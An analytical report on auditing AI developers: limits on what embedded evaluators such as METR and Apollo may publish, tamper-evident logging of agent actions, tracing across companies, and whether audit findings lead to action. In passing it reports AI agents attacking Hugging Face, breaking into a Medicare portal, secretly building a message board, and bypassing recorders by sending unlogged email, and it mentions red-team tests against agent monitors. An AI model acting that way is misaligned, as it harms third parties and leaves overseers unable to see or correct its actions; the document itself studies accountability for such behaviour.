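### Who decides what the public reads

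An auditor who sees everything may still be unable to publish it. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their text. OpenAI also suggested changes to the report's emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some edits in response. The published version notes one removal, of details about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

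To show readers whether such removals matter, the researchers opened with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR had included the same kind of statement in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence for release, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This order lets each company see the full criticism even if the public doesn't, and METR settles its conclusions before anyone negotiates over the wording. However, readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

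In July METR asked for more, proposing that companies log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated for their causes, ideally by outsiders. In October it published a proposal for assessing the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted outside researchers to have access comparable to an employee's when studying the same questions, including access to training code. They could then have examined how training produced the agents' behaviour, a question the Hugging Face inquiry had excluded.

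### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised something similar in September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him committing the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", who would check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

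Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

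In October METR joined on different terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR doesn't accept payment for assessing risk, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of evaluator, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish.

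OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, will test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

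The table compares how much control each company has over publication.

| Arrangement | Outsiders and time | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry | Three researchers, six days | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, over a one-month assessment window | Non-public evidence that the company doesn't approve |
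| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, with ongoing access | Narrow categories, including customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of the model |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but it also lets the company keep Apollo from publishing testimony that might be the only evidence of a problem. At Anthropic, METR may describe in general terms what the company removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, so an unreasonable removal would cause the company at least some embarrassment.

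There is already some evidence that working inside a company helps auditors. In March a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October METR reported on a similar three-week test at OpenAI by one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood. METR says the testers found several previously unknown weaknesses in both cases. An outsider who could only send questions to a public model could not have tested these systems.

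### Whether privacy is a pretext

Critics argue that the real obstacle is the company's power to set the terms, and that companies sometimes use privacy and trade secrets as an excuse to exercise it. Gyges contends that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees. He suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that no investigation is truly independent if the company being investigated has the final say over much of what the investigators examine.

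The Hugging Face inquiry gives the critics some support. Customers' privacy is unlikely to have been the main difficulty, because the transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests, although they may have included data that the agents took from Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove any secret from the published text, so it didn't also need to restrict the questions to keep its secrets from the public.

A developer could reply that redaction protects a secret only from readers, and that researchers who had studied its safeguards would still remember them. This is a good reason to be careful about who examines the safeguards. It is a weaker reason for excluding the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, because answering that would have required more transcripts of a kind that OpenAI had already shown the researchers. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the restriction, such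 as a shortage of staff time while it was still investigating the attack, but that reason would be unrelated to confidentiality.

Developers also have a more general defence. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore proposes to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their reasoned conclusions. This is sensible if the evaluators are free to reach unwelcome conclusions. OpenAI can point out that it invited the three researchers back twice and gave them unedited reasoning from its agents, and Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

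An auditor can test whether a company's stated worry is a pretext by offering an arrangement that protects exactly what the company says it is worried about. If the email company says it is refusing an audit to protect its customers, the auditor can offer to read the disputed email on the company's premises, with every other customer's details blanked out. If the company still refuses, it must have some other reason. The test can mislead when a company has several good reasons and mentions only one, but it forces the company to name the others. Anthropic's narrow list of removable material allows a similar test of other developers, which would have to explain why their secrets need broader protection. The comparison will be more convincing if METR's team can work at Anthropic for about a year without a leak.

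At present a developer can refuse outside auditors without giving a reason, and can choose not to invite back an auditor whose last report it disliked. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and Goyal and colleagues note that its definition was too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* says the laws in Illinois and New York are just as unlikely to compel answers about it. Even when these laws require a report, they require little more than a summary.

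## Objections that better evidence does not answer

Even if a law gave an outside auditor every log a company holds, unedited, with intact hashes and all the keys, she might still be unable to tell whether the agent sent an unlogged email or whether a logged one disclosed too much. Another company might hold part of the evidence. If she did reach a verdict, nobody would necessarily act on it.

### The email that never reached the recorder

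Suppose the company's agent sends three emails, all through the recorder. In a second case, it sends the same three and then a fourth, using its own script to connect directly to a mail server. The recorder receives the same data in both cases, so it computes the same hashes and publishes the same top hash. An auditor therefore can't tell the two cases apart by testing the log. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because the fourth email was never an input to it. Numbering the entries doesn't help either if the recorder assigns the numbers as events arrive, since the fourth email leaves no gap.

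In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe, published hashes expose a missing batch of entries, but a company that controls the recorder can drop a single event before the batch closes without leaving a trace in the log. They call this a fundamental boundary of software-based auditing. The recorder also misses anything that agents tell one another outside the recorded tools. The message board that OpenAI's agents secretly built shows that agents can create channels nobody planned for.

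The company can try to close the other routes. For example, it can give the mail password only to a *gateway*, software that passes on the agent's tool calls and records them. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway inside a secure enclave. An auditor could then check that the gateway runs a published version of the software, instead of trusting the company to have left the recording on.

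*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) promotes an early version of such a gateway, an open-source project called cMCP. cMCP checks each tool call against a written policy inside an enclave and signs a record of the decision. The paper acknowledges that the record covers what happens at the gateway but not yet what the tool on the far side does, and that an attacker with physical access to the server can extract the enclave's signing key with a device that costs less than $1,000. Even a perfect enclave proves only what the gateway did. If the agent can run commands on the company's computers, it may find another mail password there and bypass the gateway.

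A better remedy is for someone else to keep a second record. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction. They argue that an agent's own records can be useful, but can't by themselves give a third party proof that the company is unable to deny.

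Suppose the company's recorder lists 9,700 emails for a month, its mail provider lists 9,900, and 9,650 appear in both. The comparison immediately exposes 250 emails that the recorder missed and 50 that the provider missed. It also gives an estimate of how many are missing from both:

(250 × 50) / 9,650 ≈ 1.3

Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It works only if the two logs miss emails for unrelated reasons. If the agent sent a thousand emails through its own script and a different mail server, neither log would contain them and the estimate would still be about one.

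The recipient's inbox is a third record. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages on behalf of the sender's domain, so the recipient can often prove that an email came from the company. If a rule requires the company to log every email to a customer, a genuine email with no log entry is evidence that the company broke the rule.

However, this depends on a recipient noticing something wrong and complaining. Some actions are also not visible to anyone outside the company. If the agent opens 300 customers' files when it needs only one, the best second record is the database's log, which belongs to the same company. Each additional record is also another store of personal data, often held by a company the customer has never heard of.

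### What the email gave away

Now suppose the email did reach the recorder, and the company keeps only a reduced record of it. The record contains the time, the recipient's domain, the size of the text, the manager's approval and a hash of the complete email. The table shows what an auditor could learn from this record.

| Question | Field that bears on it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent send the email outside the company? | Recipient's domain | Yes |
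| Did a manager approve it first? | Approval and its time | Yes, two minutes earlier |
| Is the recipient's copy genuine? | Hash | Yes, if she supplies the copy and it matches |
| Did it disclose information that could identify a customer? | None | Undecidable from the record |

The agent might have written that a parcel was on its way or, in a message of the same length, that the dentist who opened an account in May is behind on her payments. The entries for the two messages would differ only in their hashes, which nobody can read.

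Even after reading the email, an auditor may not be able to tell whether it identifies the dentist. The sentence about her contains no name, address or account number. It identifies her to a neighbour who knows that the town has one dentist, but probably not to a supplier in another country. The auditor therefore needs both the text and some idea of what the recipient already knew. The EU's highest court took a similar view in the Banco Popular case, where whether the data counted as personal depended partly on what the recipient could find out.

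Nian and colleagues ask which rules of this kind software could decide from a record, and how much more complicated the record would have to be. Software could apply part of the rule about identifying customers by counting. Suppose 400 of the company's 40,000 customers live in the dentist's town, eight of those 400 opened an account in May, and one of the eight is a dentist. Software could count the customers who match all the details in an email and block the email if there are fewer than, say, 20. The log would need only one extra number, the count of matching customers, and an auditor could check that the rule was followed without seeing the text.

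But the software first has to recognise "the dentist" and "in May" as details about a customer, which requires interpreting the text. It can also count matches using only the facts in the company's database. If the email mentions that the customer recently appeared on television, the software may find thousands of matches even though any viewer would know who it was.

The company could instead have an AI model judge each email before the agent sends it, log the verdict and discard the text. The log would hold only the model's opinion, which nobody could check unless the recipient had kept a copy of the email. Running the model in an enclave wouldn't solve this, because an attestation shows which policy ran but not whether it was the right one, as Siddique points out.

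Encrypting each email with a separate key would let somebody read only the disputed ones, which is the best reply to this objection. But the company would still have to store the text of every email for as long as it accepts complaints. Two careful auditors could also read the same email and disagree about whether it identified the dentist, and somebody with the authority to interpret the rule would still have to decide.

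### Three companies, three logs

Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example in which no single company could settle a complaint even by opening all its files. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong.

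This kind of split is common. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the system that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be separate. They reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act and found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

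Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, so the standard's requirements for records matter a great deal. Duraphe argued in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026) that MCP had given companies better control over which agents may use which systems, but still lacked built-in standards for tracing and logging.

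The point about tracing needs qualifying, because the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) fixed the names of the fields that carry a *trace identifier*. This code travels with a request, so everyone who handles the request can add it to their own log entries. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, a trace can now follow a tool call from the user's application to the outside service and on to whatever that service calls.

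Duraphe's argument about logging is stronger. The same release began phasing out MCP's own logging feature and pointed developers to general-purpose tools such as OpenTelemetry, which leaves out message contents by default. Two companies can therefore share an identifier but have recorded little under it that they can compare. The release also removed the sessions that linked a series of requests. Siddique notes that at least one component used to have access to a whole interaction, but now each request can go to a different server and no component has access to all of it.

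Suppose all three companies in the flight example did log their requests in full, under one identifier. An auditor might find this:

| Company's agent | Request it received | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | "Book a cheap flight" | Asked for economy class, up to $300 |
| The agency's | Economy class, up to $300 | Asked for any class, at any price |
| The airline's | Any class, at any price | Sold a business-class ticket |

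Anyone who reads all three rows can see that the agency's agent dropped the limits. But the companies may not want to show one another their logs, and the agency's requests might reveal its arrangements with airlines. The companies could share only hashes instead. If the hash of what the user's agent sent matches the hash of what the agency's agent received, the request arrived unchanged, and neither company can plausibly blame the connection. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder supports a similar check, because an agent that accepts a task records the hash of the matching entry in the other agent's log.

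However, the hashes wouldn't reveal the mistake. The agency's agent sent a different request from the one it received, as it should, so the two hashes would differ whether or not it had respected the limits. The agency could perhaps prove mathematically that its outgoing price limit was no higher than the incoming one, since both are numbers, but it couldn't prove in the same way that the first agent had understood "cheap" correctly.

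Nian and colleagues list this among their open problems. They ask how several parties, each with a protected but partial record, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole. One difficulty is that a chain of records is weaker than any one of them. If each company has a 90% chance of still holding the entry an auditor needs, and the chances are independent, then

0.9³ ≈ 73% for three companies, and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% for five

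One company that deletes its logs after a month can make the question undecidable for everyone else.

Common standards would help because two companies can compare hashes only if they write the same request in exactly the same form. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, received several proposals in 2026. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording an agent's conversations. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a different format, with linked hashes and required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome.

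Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, also proposed to the IETF, is the most relevant to split evidence. They say existing trace identifiers need to carry more information, including who is acting, on whose behalf and with what permission. With those additions, the auditor in the flight example could see that the agency's agent had authority to spend only $300. But these documents are individual drafts, which anyone may submit, and the IETF hasn't adopted them as standards.

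Formal standards for logging by AI systems are further along. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. A European companion meant to support the AI Act, EN 18229-1, was open for comment, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British edition of that draft. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European standard covers how to implement logging, how to choose which events to log, and what a system's makers and users need to monitor it. VDE's list of topics doesn't include joining different companies' logs, so three companies could each follow the standard and still leave the user unable to get a refund.

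Even a complete standard couldn't make the agency hand over its log. Shared identifiers would also let anyone with access to several companies' logs track a customer across them.

### A finding that nobody acts on

After documenting its model's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the agency responsible. During that time, the agency had a vulnerability it didn't know about. Better records wouldn't have shortened the delay, because someone at OpenAI had to decide to notify the agency.

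Diakopoulos argues that information from an audit can help assign responsibility for past harm, shape rules against future harm, or prompt citizens' groups to act, but doesn't guarantee any of these. Birhane, Steed and colleagues had already called audits an "aspirational accountability measure" in *AI auditing* (2024). Diakopoulos quotes their reminder that some of AI's effects on society are "not amenable to audits". For instance, if customers gradually stop telling a company about their problems because they know an AI agent will read their messages, the agent's log won't show it.

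Their review also found audits that had consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites one of its examples, in which the UK's Information Commissioner fined TikTok for misusing children's data. The commissioner had the legal power to impose that fine, whereas a customer with equally good evidence can only complain. The paper also repeats a warning that powerful organisations can use audits to look accountable without being so, a practice called *audit-washing*. For example, the email company could publish a perfect score for its logs and never answer a complaint.

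Nian and colleagues never claimed that evidence is enough, but good evidence does help. Diakopoulos observes that the target of an audit has less room to dispute what the audit means for it when the audit is harder to fault. A company will find it harder to dismiss its own signed log than an angry customer's account.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a financial reason to check. Whoever runs the recorder would deposit money on a blockchain, and anyone who proved that the records were fraudulent could claim it. This could work well against a company that publishes two versions of its log, since a machine can verify the contradiction. It wouldn't work if the company never recorded the email, because the log would contain no contradiction to find. Nor would it work if the company's agent described the dentist, because no machine can conclusively decide whether that broke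 the rule. The reward would therefore mostly encourage people to find tampering, which cryptography already makes easy to detect.

A contract or a law could also specify in advance what happens if a record is missing. For example, a booking agency that couldn't produce its log within the period for complaints would have to refund the ticket. That would give the agency a reason to keep good records, and the user wouldn't need to prove which agent went wrong. But a customer who buys one ticket can't negotiate such a rule with an agency, so somebody else would have to impose it.

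The objections from cost and privacy also become stronger when companies rarely act on the evidence. Suppose customers make 1,000 justified complaints a year, and the company opens its records for 200 of them and puts something right in 50. The records then help with only 5% of justified complaints, but the company still pays to store every email and exposes everyone mentioned in them. A customer could reasonably refuse to be in that record even if she would accept an identical one at a company that dealt with every complaint.

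The same reasoning applies to data minimisation. A company may claim that it needs to keep six months of emails to settle complaints, but this is hard to believe if it rarely settles any. A regulator could test the claim without reading the emails, by asking how many complaints led someone to consult them and what the company did next.
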